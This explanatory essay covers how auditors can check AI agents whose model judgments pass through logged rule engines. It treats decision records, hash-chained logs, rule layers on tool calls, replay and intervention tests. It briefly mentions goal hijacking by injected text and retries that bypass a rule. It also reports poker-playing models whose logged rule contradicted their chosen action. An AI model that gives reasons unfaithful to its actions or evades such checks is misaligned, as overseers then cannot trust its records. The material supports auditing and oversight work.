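# Auditing AI agents by passing model judgments through explicit, logged decision rules

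## What a logged decision layer is and what an auditor can ask of it

An AI agent is a program that uses a trained model to take actions, such as paying a refund, settling an insurance claim or steering a car. In many agents, the model itself picks each action. In others, the model answers one narrow question, such as whether a photo shows damage, and ordinary software then applies written rules to the answer and acts. The program logs each step. The log is meant to support a *post hoc audit*, in which someone investigating a complaint months later finds out what the agent did and why, and judges whether it should have.

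A *learned judgment* is an output of a trained model (a label, a score, a yes or no) that a later step treats as a fact. The *decision layer* is the part of the agent where written rules turn learned judgments into a choice of action. A *rule engine* is the software that applies those rules. It gives the same answer whenever it gets the same inputs, which a language model often does not. The *decision record* is the log entry for one decision and contains the inputs, learned judgment, rule applied, action, time and versions. Many models supply a *stated reason*, which is an explanation in words that comes with the judgment or the action.

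The main alternative is an agent whose model plans and acts in a single loop. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes this design. A large language model, which is trained on text to produce text, gets instructions and a set of tools, such as functions that look up an order or send money. It picks a tool, reads the result and picks again until it gives a final answer or reaches a limit on turns. The guide compares a rules engine to a checklist and the agent to a seasoned investigator, who notices a suspicious pattern even where nobody has broken a clear rule. It names refund approval as a job that suits such an agent. This is a fair argument for the loop, since written rules handle exceptions badly. But the loop's log is a transcript of what the model wrote and which tools it called, and an auditor will find no point in it where a written rule determined the action.

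Many systems fall somewhere in between. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) distinguishes fully autonomous agents, which decide which tools to use, in what order, and when to stop, from workflows, whose designers fix the path in advance. One of its examples is a moderation pipeline that extracts a post, classifies it, applies the moderation rules and routes the result. This pipeline has a decision layer, but a workflow lacks one if it leaves the final choice to a model.

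Rules can also apply after the model chooses, only to block some of the options. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026), language models play hidden-role games. The model proposes a vote or a night action, a parser extracts it, and a validator checks that the game allows that role to take it in that phase. An auditor can rerun the validator to confirm that a vote was legal, but not to learn why the model voted for that player. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) goes further for agents that modify themselves, giving fixed checks the controlling authority and keeping the model as a "bounded advisor" on questions of meaning that no mechanical check can settle.

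Insurers already run systems roughly like this. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that in German pet insurance, software reads the invoice, models check fields such as the date and policy number against the policy, and uncertain cases go to people. Fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of claims in 2025. The company is more cautious in Australia, where seven AI agents handle claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* explains that the last agent summarises what the others decided, and a person makes the payment decision. An auditor should treat that summary with some care because an AI agent wrote it, which makes it closer to a stated reason than to a decision record. The outputs it summarises need to be on file too.

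### Origin in expert systems

The idea goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that reasoned with rules collected from human specialists. MYCIN, built at Stanford, advised physicians on infections. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, traces its explanations to a debugging aid, Edward Shortliffe's RULE command, which displayed the program's current rule in the programming language LISP. The group realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify to a physician the question the program was asking. Randall Davis turned the command into WHY, added a second command, HOW, and built a "history tree" of the program's reasoning. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the tree listed the rules MYCIN had tried under each goal, whether each had succeeded and, if not, why it had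 failed. It also includes a session in which a user asks how MYCIN established the result of a staining test on a bacterium, and MYCIN answers "You said so", with the number of the question. The trace ended at a person who could be questioned, whereas in the agents discussed here it ends at the output of a trained model.

### A worked example: a refund of £480

Suppose an online shop sells kitchen appliances and uses an agent to handle claims. A customer writes that a coffee machine arrived with a cracked water tank, claims £480 and attaches a photo. The agent passes the message and the photo to a model and asks whether damage is visible. The model returns "yes", a confidence of 0.83 and a sentence of explanation. The rule engine pays a claim automatically if the model answers "yes", the confidence is at least 0.80 and the amount is at most £500. It sends every other claim to a member of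 staff. This claim meets all three conditions, so the engine pays the £480 without anyone at the shop looking at the photo.

The decision record might read as follows.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 20417; 3 March 2026, 14:06:22 | Places the decision in order among the others |
| Inputs | Customer's message; photo file; sum claimed, £480 | Sees what the agent had to go on |
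| Learned judgment | Damage visible: yes; confidence 0.83 | Sees what the rule took as fact |
| Stated reason | "A crack runs down the front of the water tank." | Compares it with the photo, and tests it |
| Model version | Damage model 4.1, prompt 12 | Knows which model and instructions to rerun |
| Rule applied | Refund rule 7, version 3: pay if damage visible, confidence ≥ 0.80, sum ≤ £500; otherwise send to staff | Recomputes the result |
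| Conditions | Yes: met. 0.83 ≥ 0.80: met. 480 ≤ 500: met | Finds the condition that decided a disputed case |
| Action | Pay £480; payment reference 88-1532 | Matches it against the bank's records |
| Seal | Code computed from this entry and the one before | Detects later changes |

An investigation usually has to start with the version fields. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose mortgage assistant has steered a customer towards an unsuitable product. The reviewers first have to know which model, prompt template and settings were live that day, and in many companies that information is scattered across configuration files and email threads. The paper's proposed audit trail is broader than a decision record, covering a model from its training data to its operation and including who approved each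 step.

### Six questions for the auditor

An auditor with record 20417 on the desk can ask six things about it, listed here roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

1. Is the record intact?
2. Is it complete?
3. Did the action follow from the rule?
4. Was the rule right?
5. Was the judgment right?
6. What produced the judgment?

The auditor can determine from the record alone whether the action followed from the rule, and can mostly determine whether the record is intact. Answering the other four questions requires evidence beyond the record.

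Keeping the log intact is largely an engineering problem. If every entry contains a code computed from the entry before it, a later change to the £480 entry breaks the chain, and the auditor needs only a copy of the latest code kept outside the shop's control. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) builds an agent around a ledger that the software can only add to, a kind of design the next section discusses. Such safeguards do not help if an entry was false when it was written.

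Completeness is harder to check because the auditor is looking for missing records. A *bypass* is any route by which information or actions avoid the decision layer and so go unrecorded there. For example, if a clerk issues refunds from the payment provider's website, or the model calls the payment tool directly, the log will omit those payments even if every entry in it is correct. The auditor can find such omissions by starting with the bank statement and looking for a decision record for every payment.

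Retries are a less visible way to bypass the rule. Suppose a borderline photo passes the 0.80 threshold on three model calls out of ten, and the program tries up to three times but logs only the call that succeeded. The chance of a payment is then 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, rather than the 30% the shop expects. The record of each payment looks exactly like the one above. By contrast, *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* links invalid outputs, retries and fallbacks in its hidden-role games to the same decision trace as the final action.

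The design exists to make it easy to check whether an action followed from the rule. The auditor does this by *replay*, which means running a recorded decision again from its stored inputs to see whether the same result follows. (Ojewale and colleagues also use the word for recomputing the codes that seal a log, which is a different check.) Here the auditor takes the stored judgment as given and reruns only the rule. Damage is visible, the confidence of 0.83 is at least 0.80, and the amount of £480 is at most £500, so the rule requires payment, and the log shows a payment of £480. A script can repeat this check on a million entries overnight, and can also list the customers who met all three conditions but weren't paid. Small recording errors can make replay unreliable. If the log rounds a confidence of 0.797 to 0.80, replay will produce a payment where the live system correctly sent the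 claim to staff.

Replaying a decision doesn't show whether £500 and 0.80 were sensible numbers. MYCIN's builders met this problem when they tried to use its rules to teach medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but the program didn't contain that reason, so it could show students the rule without being able to justify it. Clancey also found that MYCIN tried its rules in the order people had typed them in, which an auditor could easily mistake for deliberate policy. The evidence that a rule is sensible therefore has to come from whoever wrote it, ideally through a logged approval with an owner and a rationale, as Ojewale and colleagues recommend.

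Some of the checking is plain arithmetic. Suppose the confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that of all the judgments scored 0.83 about 83% are correct. (Nothing guarantees this, and the auditor has to test it on past cases.) Then 17 of every 100 payments like this one go out on photos that show no damage, an average loss of £81.60 per claim. Say a clerk can look at a photo for £5 and always gets it right. With confidence *c*, sum *s* and checking cost *k*, automatic payment is the cheaper course only when

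(1 − *c*) × *s* < *k*.

A £480 claim meets that condition only if the confidence is about 0.99 or higher. At a confidence of 0.80, only claims under £25 meet it. On these invented figures, the rule engine correctly applied a foolish rule that the shop had set.

In the refund case, the judgment itself raises two separate questions, whether the photo shows a crack and whether the coffee machine had one. The auditor can answer the first by looking at the photo, but that doesn't settle the second, because the photo may be fake. Fraudsters have used AI-made pictures of damaged goods to claim refunds on Vinted, Amazon and Fnac, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms* (2026). Modern Retail (2026) describes a similar case at the bedding company Boll & Branch, where one damage photo looked so artificial that it prompted a review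 of recent tickets, which turned up a handful more. If a fake is good enough, "damage visible: yes" correctly describes the picture, the rule applies and replay confirms it, but the shop still loses £480 because the rule assumes that the picture shows the machine's real condition.

Evidence about the object has to come from outside the log, and mostly before the payment, because six months later the coffee machine may well have been thrown away. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's advice to insurers, suggests photos from several angles with an object for scale, the original image files, live video in which an adjuster tells the claimant where to point the camera, and more in-person visits. It also warns against delaying or wrongly denying honest claims. It is cheaper to follow up a sample of claims. Allianz compares its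 AI outputs with the outcomes of claims, which shows how often the models are wrong but can't settle a claim that nobody followed up.

The last question is what made the model answer "yes". The stated reason mentions a crack in the water tank. The model may have relied on the crack itself or on the customer's message, which came in with the photo and said the tank was cracked. A record or a stated reason is *faithful* if it reports what in fact produced the action, so a reason can be true of the photo without being faithful. Logging alone does not show whether a reason is faithful. Ojewale and colleagues write that audit trails give "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation". Rerunning the model on the same photo and message does not show this either, because a second "yes" could have the same hidden cause as the first.

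An *intervention test* can help. The auditor changes one recorded item, such as the stated reason, and checks whether the action changes with it. For example, the auditor could retouch the photo to remove the crack and leave the message alone, then restore the crack and delete the message. If the answer stays "yes" without the crack and turns to "no" without the message, the stated reason was not faithful. The test requires the model version named in the record, which the shop may no longer be able to run.

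Editing the model's stated reason in the record cannot change the payment, because the refund rule uses only the label, the confidence and the sum. The reason could have influenced the label, but only if the model wrote the reason first. The record can therefore correctly show why the agent paid even if the stated reason, its most readable line, is wrong about why the model reported damage. A later section covers experiments on how often stated reasons fail such tests.

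### Robots and vehicles

Engineers who build robots and cars make a similar distinction between modular stacks and end-to-end models. A *modular stack* has separate stages for perception (what is around the vehicle), prediction (where it will go next), planning (what to do about it) and control (steering and brakes), and the stages pass readable values to one another. If the perception stage outputs "bicycle, 20 metres ahead", that label is a learned judgment. A planner that follows written rules is a decision layer, so all six questions apply to it. An *end-to-end model* is a single trained model that turns sensor input into movement without readable decision stages in between. An auditor can still check that its log is intact and ask whether the car should have braked, but can't replay the decision because the model has no written rule.

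Some newer systems, such as *vision-language-action models*, take in images and text and produce both words and movements, so a log may hold "slowing for the cyclist" next to a braking command. This sentence is a stated reason, though it looks like a perception stage's reading followed by a planner's decision. Unless written code connects it to the brakes, only an intervention test can show whether it affected the braking.

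## Rule engines placed between a language model and its actions

When an agent's model chooses its own tools and writes the arguments, a rule engine made of ordinary software can check each proposed call against written rules before it runs. Microsoft (2026) released an open-source package of this kind, the Agent Governance Toolkit, in April 2026.

### Checking each tool call

In a code example from Microsoft, an agent proposes a database query that would fetch every row of a customer table. The program passes the agent's name, the tool's name and the text of the query to the policy engine, which returns a yes or a no with a reason. If the answer is yes, the program runs the query; otherwise it stops with an error that contains the reason. When two rules conflict, the example's settings give priority to the one that denies the call.

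In that code, the tool receives "sanitized" arguments, so the query that ran may differ from the one the model wrote, and the record should contain both. A developer also has to add the check by hand, and any other part of the program that queries the database directly bypasses it. A developer post by Microsoft (2026) describes a tighter arrangement, in which the toolkit plugs into the company's Agent Framework and checks every tool call, resource access and message between agents. Each check takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

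Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (2026), a short design record, explains why language models should be kept out of the allow-or-deny step. Using a model there adds tens to hundreds of milliseconds to every action, and its answers vary. The designers did not want enforcement to depend on "model mood, prompt quality, or external inference availability". They use rules written in structured text files or in the policy languages Rego and Cedar, which give the same outcome each time and take little enough compute to run before every action. The record acknowledges that any subtle reading of free text then has to happen elsewhere, for instance when people draft the policies.

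Rules about tool names and arguments have a considerable limitation. Such a rule can cap a refund at £500, but it can't establish that the coffee machine being refunded was broken. If the rule depends on that fact, a person or a model has to supply it.

The toolkit itself may contain an example. Microsoft lists a "semantic intent classifier" inside the policy engine as the defence against goal hijacking, in which an attacker's text redirects the agent. Software that classifies intent from free text is usually a trained model. If this one is, and it isn't a large language model, the design still complies with the wording of ADR 0004. But the policy engine would be relying on a trained model's judgment, and to make the decision replayable, the log would have to include the classifier's version and output.

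According to Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, the toolkit logs every attempted tool call, every policy decision and every execution outcome. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools.) Because these are logged separately, an auditor can find the calls that the rules blocked and the permitted calls that then failed. Each agent also has a trust score between 0 and 1,000, which falls when the agent breaks a rule. If a policy uses that score, replaying a decision requires the score from that time, which may differ from the current one. Microsoft's published list of design records includes one titled "Fail Closed on Errors". Failing closed usually means blocking an action when the check itself breaks.

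According to Microsoft's *Tutorial 04 — Audit Logging & Compliance*, auditors will want to know an agent's exact actions and who gave permission for them. The log is well suited to showing both, but the policy engine is not involved in the separate question of why the model proposed the call.

### What a hash chain proves

Anyone with access to the disk can edit an ordinary log file and leave no trace. Microsoft's *ADR-0017* gives this as the reason for linking the toolkit's log entries in a hash chain. The designers rejected a blockchain as too slow and too complicated to run.

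A hash function computes a short code from any piece of data. The toolkit uses SHA-256, whose codes are 256 bits long. The same data always produce the same code, a change of one letter produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. In a chain, the code for each entry depends on the entry and on the code before it. If *r*ₙ is the *n*th entry and *H* is the hash function, then

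*h*ₙ = *H*(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁).

Suppose a manager changes "denied" to "allowed" in entry 2. An auditor who recomputes the code for entry 2 gets a result that doesn't match the stored one. The manager can overwrite the stored code too, but the code for entry 3 was computed from the old one, so entry 3 then fails the same check. To hide the edit, the manager has to recompute every later code in the log.

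Hashing is fast, so a manager who controls the whole file can rebuild a long hash chain in seconds. The rebuilt chain will end in a different code, so an auditor needs a recent code from outside the company's control to compare it with. If the company sends its latest code to an outside party every midnight, it can still rewrite or delete today's entries until midnight. The auditor therefore has to ask who holds the outside copy and how often it is updated. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* lets each developer choose where entries are stored, so the answer will vary among users of the toolkit.

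*Agent Audit Trail*, an individual's draft posted with the internet standards body IETF and not an adopted standard, proposes a common format for hash-chained agent logs. It fixes how each record is written, because the same fields in a different order would produce a different hash. To protect privacy, it allows a log to store hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the full text. An auditor can then confirm that a document produced later is the one the agent received. But the document can't be recovered from its hash, so replay is impossible if the company has discarded the original.

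A valid chain also isn't evidence that an entry was true. If a model wrongly reports a crack, the codes will still be valid. The chain fixes the order of the entries, but their times can be wrong if the clock was wrong, and the codes won't reveal the error.

### A proof about the ledger

Agentic Redux, an architecture Sterling published in June 2026, addresses what the agents themselves might do, whereas a hash chain guards against people who tamper with the log. In Sterling's opening example, two agents share a $100,000 budget. One can spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each purchase is within the budget, but neither agent can see what the other is doing, so both may buy at once and spend $105,000.

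Agentic Redux prevents this by letting agents propose changes but never make them. Each agent receives only the part of the system's data that it needs for its job. It may consult a language model before it proposes something. All proposals go to a single component, which Sterling calls the meta-agent. Despite the name, it is a fixed checklist of *invariants*, conditions that must always hold, such as "total spending is at most $100,000". It deals with one proposal at a time:

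1. It computes the state the system would be in if it accepted the proposal.
2. It tests that state against each invariant in a fixed order.
3. If every invariant holds, the new state takes effect and the ledger gains an entry marked "approved".
4. If one fails, the old state remains and the ledger gains an entry marked "rejected" or "escalated", with the name of the failed invariant and a message.

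In the example, if the $45,000 purchase goes through first, the meta-agent computes a total of $105,000 for the second proposal and rejects it.

Sterling proves two theorems about this design in a typed lambda calculus, a small formal language for reasoning about programs. Every expression has a type, such as "action" or "time", and exact rules govern how it runs. The proof represents everything unpredictable (model replies, human decisions, the order in which agents act) as one arbitrary sequence, ω. The first theorem is that if the starting state satisfies the invariants, every state the system can reach also satisfies them, for every possible ω. This holds even if a model hallucinates or an attacker writes its replies.

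The proof is by induction. In the language, only an approval can change the state, and an approval happens only after the new state has passed every invariant. So if the state is good before a step, it is good afterwards, because it is either unchanged or has just passed every invariant. Sterling reports that a language model wrote about 90% of the appendix with the formal proofs and that earlier versions of some proofs had errors, but this proof is short enough to check by hand.

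By the second theorem, each decision by the meta-agent adds exactly one entry to the ledger, no other step writes to it, and no step alters an earlier entry.

The guarantees depend on several assumptions. The invariants must be right, because the system enforces a bad one just as strictly. The code must also behave like the calculus. Sterling concedes that real software has bugs and advises builders to wrap each agent in a governance layer as well, naming Microsoft's Agent Framework as one source. Finally, the ledger is append-only for the program's own steps, but a database administrator could still edit it directly, and Sterling's formal ledger entry has no hash to expose the change.

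The log entries also give an auditor limited information. Each has a number, a time, the outcome, the proposed action and, after a failure, the invariant and the message. The entries don't include the prompt, the model's reply, the model version or the data given to the agent. Sterling's overview describes each approval as logging the new state along with proof that the invariants hold, but the formal definition includes neither. The auditor can rebuild the state by applying the approved actions in order if someone kept the starting state and the right version of the code. The log also has no entry when an agent fails to propose an action it should have proposed.

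### A drug test in Arizona

Sterling designed the architecture for medical billing under AHCCCS, Arizona's public health insurance programme, which pays for two kinds of urine drug test. A presumptive test gives a general result, such as "opioids detected". A definitive test costs more and identifies the drug and its concentration. The programme's limit on definitive tests depends on how long the patient has gone without a positive result. It covers one every seven days during the first 30 days, and three in any 90-day period once the patient has gone more than 90 days.

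Sterling's example is a patient called David, who has been clean for more than 90 days. His definitive test on March 23 is negative. On March 26 a presumptive test detects opioids, and the clinic orders a definitive test the same day to confirm. A biller whose records still show David in the 90-day group would count this as the second of three permitted tests. But the positive result has put him back in the first group, where the programme covers one test in seven days, so it won't pay for a new test three days after the last one.

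In Sterling's version, one agent handles lab orders, another handles billing and a third tracks how long each patient has been abstinent. None of them has enough information to assess David's claim correctly, but the meta-agent does because it tests the proposed claim against the combined state. The ledger would then record the rejection and the name of the coverage rule, so the clinic could tell David which rule blocked the claim.

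Arizona's rules require a person to decide how to respond to a relapse, so Sterling adds a queue for a human supervisor. If an invariant fails in a way that calls for human review, all other activity stops until the supervisor decides. The supervisor may approve a state that breaks the invariants, after which the first theorem no longer applies. The ledger records who made the decision, the state they approved and whether that state satisfied each invariant, so a script can list every override. The ledger has a field for the supervisor's reason when they reject a state but not when they approve one, although an auditor would care more about approvals, because that is where a person has set the rules aside.

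### Rules written by a model and applied by a solver

Writing the rules for such systems is most of the work in law. In 1986, a group that included Marek Sergot and Robert Kowalski translated the British Nationality Act 1981 into a logic program by hand. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), Simpson, Kozak and Doake describe a system in which a language model does the translation. All three work for Aethis, which develops the system and is trying it out with British immigration solicitors, who still make the decisions.

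The model reads the Act and the official guidance and writes rules in a restricted language, citing a clause for each. Software checks the citations and, if one is missing or wrong, looks for the most similar passage, though it can pick the wrong one. The rules must pass test cases written by experts before anyone uses them. An SMT solver then applies the rules. This type of program checks whether a set of logical conditions on numbers, dates and yes-or-no values can all be true at once. The solver returns the answer with the conditions it evaluated and the clauses they came from.

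The authors were interested in exceptions to exceptions. One of their test statutes, invented for the purpose, covers spacecraft crews. An applicant needs 500 flight hours and a licence (*A*). People aged 60 or over are exempt (*B*), unless the mission is orbital (*C*). Anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt in any case (*D*). The applicant meets the requirement if

*A* ∨ (*B* ∧ ¬*C*) ∨ *D*,

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Take someone aged 59 with 1,000 hours and no licence. *A* is false without the licence and *B* is false at 59, but *D* is true, so the applicant qualifies. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both rejected this applicant on three runs out of three. GPT-5.4 got it right each time.

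To compare the solver with models that apply the rules directly, Simpson and colleagues gave the models the full legal text and the applicant's details as labelled values, and asked for a yes or no. They ran each case three times and took the majority answer. Of the 225 cases, 99 were on two requirements for British citizenship, 68 on the spacecraft statute and 58 on an invented insurance policy for construction projects. They repeated part of the test in April, with 16 more construction cases. The table gives the number of wrong answers.

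| Model | Citizenship, March | Spacecraft, March | Spacecraft, April | Construction, March | Construction, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 99 | 7 of 68 (10%) | 1 of 68 (1%) | – | 0 of 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 99 | 6 of 68 (9%) | 8 of 68 (12%) | – | 2 of 74 (3%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 99 | 0 of 68 | – | 2 of 58 (3%) | 0 of 74 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1 of 99 (1%) | 17 of 68 (25%) | – | – | – |
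| GPT-4.1-mini | – | – | – | 12 of 58 (21%) | 9 of 74 (12%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 0 of 68 | – | 0 of 74 |

The strongest models made no mistakes on the real law. The failures that give the paper its title came from the invented texts, which have deeper chains of exceptions. According to the paper, other parts of citizenship law have equally deep chains, but its tests didn't include them.

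Simpson and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 ten more times on each of the seven spacecraft cases it had failed. It got all 70 runs wrong, so taking a majority vote wouldn't have helped. A prompt that warned about exceptions reduced wrongful rejections from seven to four, but it made the results worse overall because the model now also accepted 20 applicants it should have rejected.

The solver scored 225 out of 225 on a test that used rules no language model had written. Those same rules defined the correct answers, so the score shows only that the solver follows the rules it is given. The test did not measure how well a model translates an Act of Parliament into rules, a problem the paper says it has not solved.

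By April the best models were almost as accurate as the solver, so the paper added 20 harder construction cases. The solver got all 20 right, as did GPT-5.4 set to low reasoning effort. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on its default setting got 19, and Opus 4.7 got 18. On this evidence, accuracy is no longer a strong reason to prefer the solver to a good model. The better reason is that the solver gives an auditor an exact list of conditions that anyone can evaluate again and get the same result.

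### Repeating a recorded decision

Replaying a rule gives the same result in December as it did in March. Calling the model again with the same input may not.

One cause is sampling. A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, called a token, and the software around it usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. Some companies don't let users change the temperature. Simpson and colleagues could set it for the Claude models but not for the GPT-5 family.

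Even at temperature zero, a model's answer can change because of rounding. Many models store their numbers in a 16-bit format called BF16, which can represent only even whole numbers just above 256. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 does the same. But if the computer adds the two 1s first and then adds 256, it gets 258. Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, so real discrepancies are much smaller, but the order of addition still matters. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word. Engineers can make the order independent of the batch, but this usually slows the server.

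The model may also have changed. In April, Opus 4.6 correctly answered at least six of the seven spacecraft cases it had failed in March, under the same model name and with the same prompt. All 70 earlier attempts at these cases were wrong, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A customer can't tell whether the company changed the model or the software that runs it. GPT-5.3 became unavailable between the two tests, and attempts to repeat its results returned an error message that no such model existed.

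Poor records can do as much damage. Earlier versions of *Confidently Wrong* reported that GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort got only 7 of 11 construction cases right. When Simpson and colleagues tried to reproduce this, they found no saved script for the figure, and a fresh run scored 11 out of 11. They suspect a fault in the original test but can't rule out a change in the model, so they withdrew the result. In another case, their software had cut some of GPT-5.3's responses short and counted the empty answers as errors, a fault that a log recording only "wrong" would have hidden. Correcting it raised the model's score from 27% to 64%.

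A simulation in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides a much fuller record. It modelled an economy of 300 firms that choose whether to buy AI services and whether to insure against losses when those services fail. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, made the firms' decisions and negotiated prices. Six runs produced 179,926 decisions and 82,637 rounds of negotiation, for a total of 262,563 points at which the program relied on the model. The table lists what someone would need to repeat a model call and what the simulation recorded.

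| What to store | Why | Recorded in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model | A company can change a model and keep its name | Qwen3-8B, with a 40-character code for the exact version |
| Tokenizer and chat template | They turn the text into the model's actual input | Both, from the same version |
| The complete prompt | A small change in wording can change the answer | Kept for every decision |
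| Sampling settings | They control randomness and length | Temperature 0, at most 220 tokens, engine seed 0 |
| Software versions | An update can change the order of arithmetic | vLLM 0.10.2, PyTorch 2.8.0, CUDA 12.8 and others |
| Hardware and number format | Different chips may round differently | Nvidia H100 chips, BF16 |
| Requests in the same batch | Batch size can affect rounding | A limit of 16 at a time, but no list of which ran together |
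| The raw response | It allows replay of the rule without the model | Every response, including any the program couldn't read |

Even here, an exact repeat isn't certain, because nobody can reconstruct the batches. For many purposes that doesn't matter, since an auditor can replay the rule from the stored response alone. An intervention test does require the model, and it makes sense to run the original input several times first. If the unedited input already gives "no" one time in ten, a single "no" after an edit is weak evidence that the edit changed the answer. When a company hosts the model on its own servers, customers can't keep the weights, so they may have only the raw response to work from later.

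### From a model's score to an action

The simulation also shows how a program can override a model's stated choice. When a firm considers giving up its AI service, the model returns a choice to keep or abandon the service and a score between 0 and 1. The program has the firm abandon the service if the score is at least 0.62 and keep it otherwise, even if the model chose differently. A reply of "keep" with a score of 0.70 would end with the firm abandoning the service. Yuan and colleagues store the raw reply, the values the program extracted from it and the final action, so an auditor can see where the program overrode the model's choice.

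Adoption works similarly, but the threshold varies. The program calculates it from the firm's circumstances, including past losses and how many of its neighbours use AI, and keeps it between 0.55 and 0.935. The firm adopts only if the model answers yes and returns a score at least 0.026 above the threshold. An auditor can recompute the threshold and the decision from the stored values.

The scores may be uninformative because the program includes any applicable threshold in the model's input. A model given a threshold of 0.70 can return 0.75 to go with a "yes", in which case the score adds nothing to the answer. The required format also puts the yes-or-no answer first, then the score, then the reason. If the model writes them in that order, the reason can't have influenced the answer unless the model had in some sense settled on the reason beforehand.

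The program handled failed replies well. It could read the model's first response at 262,552 of the 262,563 points. At the other 11, it asked the model to repair its response, which worked ten times. In the last case, it applied a fixed rule and logged why. The log keeps every response in order, so it shows whether an answer came from the first attempt or a later one.

### Facts supplied by a model

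The citizenship and spacecraft tests supplied the applicant's age and flight hours as labelled values, but in real applications someone has to extract such values from letters, forms and scanned certificates. Simpson and colleagues tested this extraction on LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks. Sonnet 4.6 read each case and filled in the values, and the solver applied rules that a model had helped to write. The combination got 900 of 949 cases right, compared with 871 for Sonnet 4.6 working alone.

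Most of that gain came from three tasks that require combining several conditions, such as deciding whether a statement counts as hearsay. On these tasks, errors fell from 24 to 3 in 99 cases. The researchers had picked them because they suited the system, and had seen the test cases while refining the rules. On six tasks drawn at random, errors fell only from 54 to 46 in 850 cases, which could easily be chance. Most of these six tasks depend on a single condition, such as whether a contract clause limits damages. The model decides whether the condition holds, and the solver does little more than pass on the answer.

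Rerunning the stored rule on the stored values would not reveal any of the combined system's 49 errors, because it would produce the recorded answers again. To find the source of an error, an auditor has to read the contract or witness statement and work out whether the model extracted the wrong value or the rule was wrong.

Agentic Redux has the same gap. Suppose the agent that tracks David's abstinence misreads the laboratory's March 26 report and proposes to record the result as negative. No invariant forbids a negative result, so the meta-agent approves the entry. David stays in the 90-day group, the second definitive test appears to be covered, and the meta-agent approves that claim too. Both theorems still hold. The ledger contains two properly approved entries, and the only evidence of the mistake is the laboratory's report, which isn't in the ledger.

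## Experiments on whether an agent's recorded reason caused its action

A rule engine's log identifies the rule behind each payment, but many agents have no rule engine. In those agents, the model reads the rules in its instructions, writes out some reasoning and chooses the action itself. The log can look just like a decision record, with facts, a rule and a conclusion in order, but the model wrote all of it and may have reached the action some other way.

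### Poker agents that write down their rule

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested such logs by having language models play Texas Hold'em poker. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise. Poker suits this test because a program can work out a sensible action for every decision from two numbers. *Equity* is the share of the pot that the player can expect to win. *Pot odds* are the amount the player must put in to call, divided by the size of the pot after the call. If a player must add 20 chips to a pot of 100, the pot odds are 20/120, or about 0.167.

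In the main test, the rule required the agents to raise when their equity exceeded the pot odds by more than 0.05, fold when it was below the pot odds, and call otherwise.

Before each move, the agent wrote four labelled lines giving its equity estimate, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. It then gave the move in a format the poker program could read. To check the moves, Wang's program estimated the equity by simulating the rest of the hand 500 times and applied much the same rule. The resulting reference action isn't perfect play, which is too hard to compute for a table of several players.

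Wang splits faithfulness into two steps. The step from reasoning to conclusion is sound if the decision line follows from the numbers and the rule above it. The step from conclusion to action is sound if the move matches the decision line.

In one logged hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, and wrote out the rule correctly. With those pot odds, the threshold for raising was 0.217, so the rule required a raise. The agent instead wrote "call" on the decision line and called, explaining that the hand's "marginal strength" did not justify raising. The logged rule therefore did not produce the call. Calling would still have gained 0.42 × 120 − 20 = 30.4 chips on average in the 100-chip pot above, ignoring later bets.

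The table gives the results by model. An error is a decision that differed from the reference action. Wang did not run the four-line test on Gemini.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move differed from the decision line | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Errors that contradicted the written rule, as a share of all decisions | 11.3% | – | 3.1% |
| The same, as a share of classified errors | 33.4% | – | 8.4% |
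| Errors from a poor equity estimate, as a share of classified errors | 37.8% | – | 51.5% |
| Errors on close calls, as a share of classified errors | 28.8% | – | 40.1% |

The agents nearly always made the move they had announced. Wang also tried a cruder method, using a program to infer the decision from phrases in the free text, such as "best to call". On the same measure, this method produced mismatch rates of 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. Most of these mismatches were the program's errors, because players usually mention several moves in their reasoning before settling on one. An auditor who searched free-text reasons this way would wrongly accuse an agent of contradicting itself about a quarter of the time. A labelled decision line avoids the problem if the model writes one, but DeepSeek did so in only 62% of its responses.

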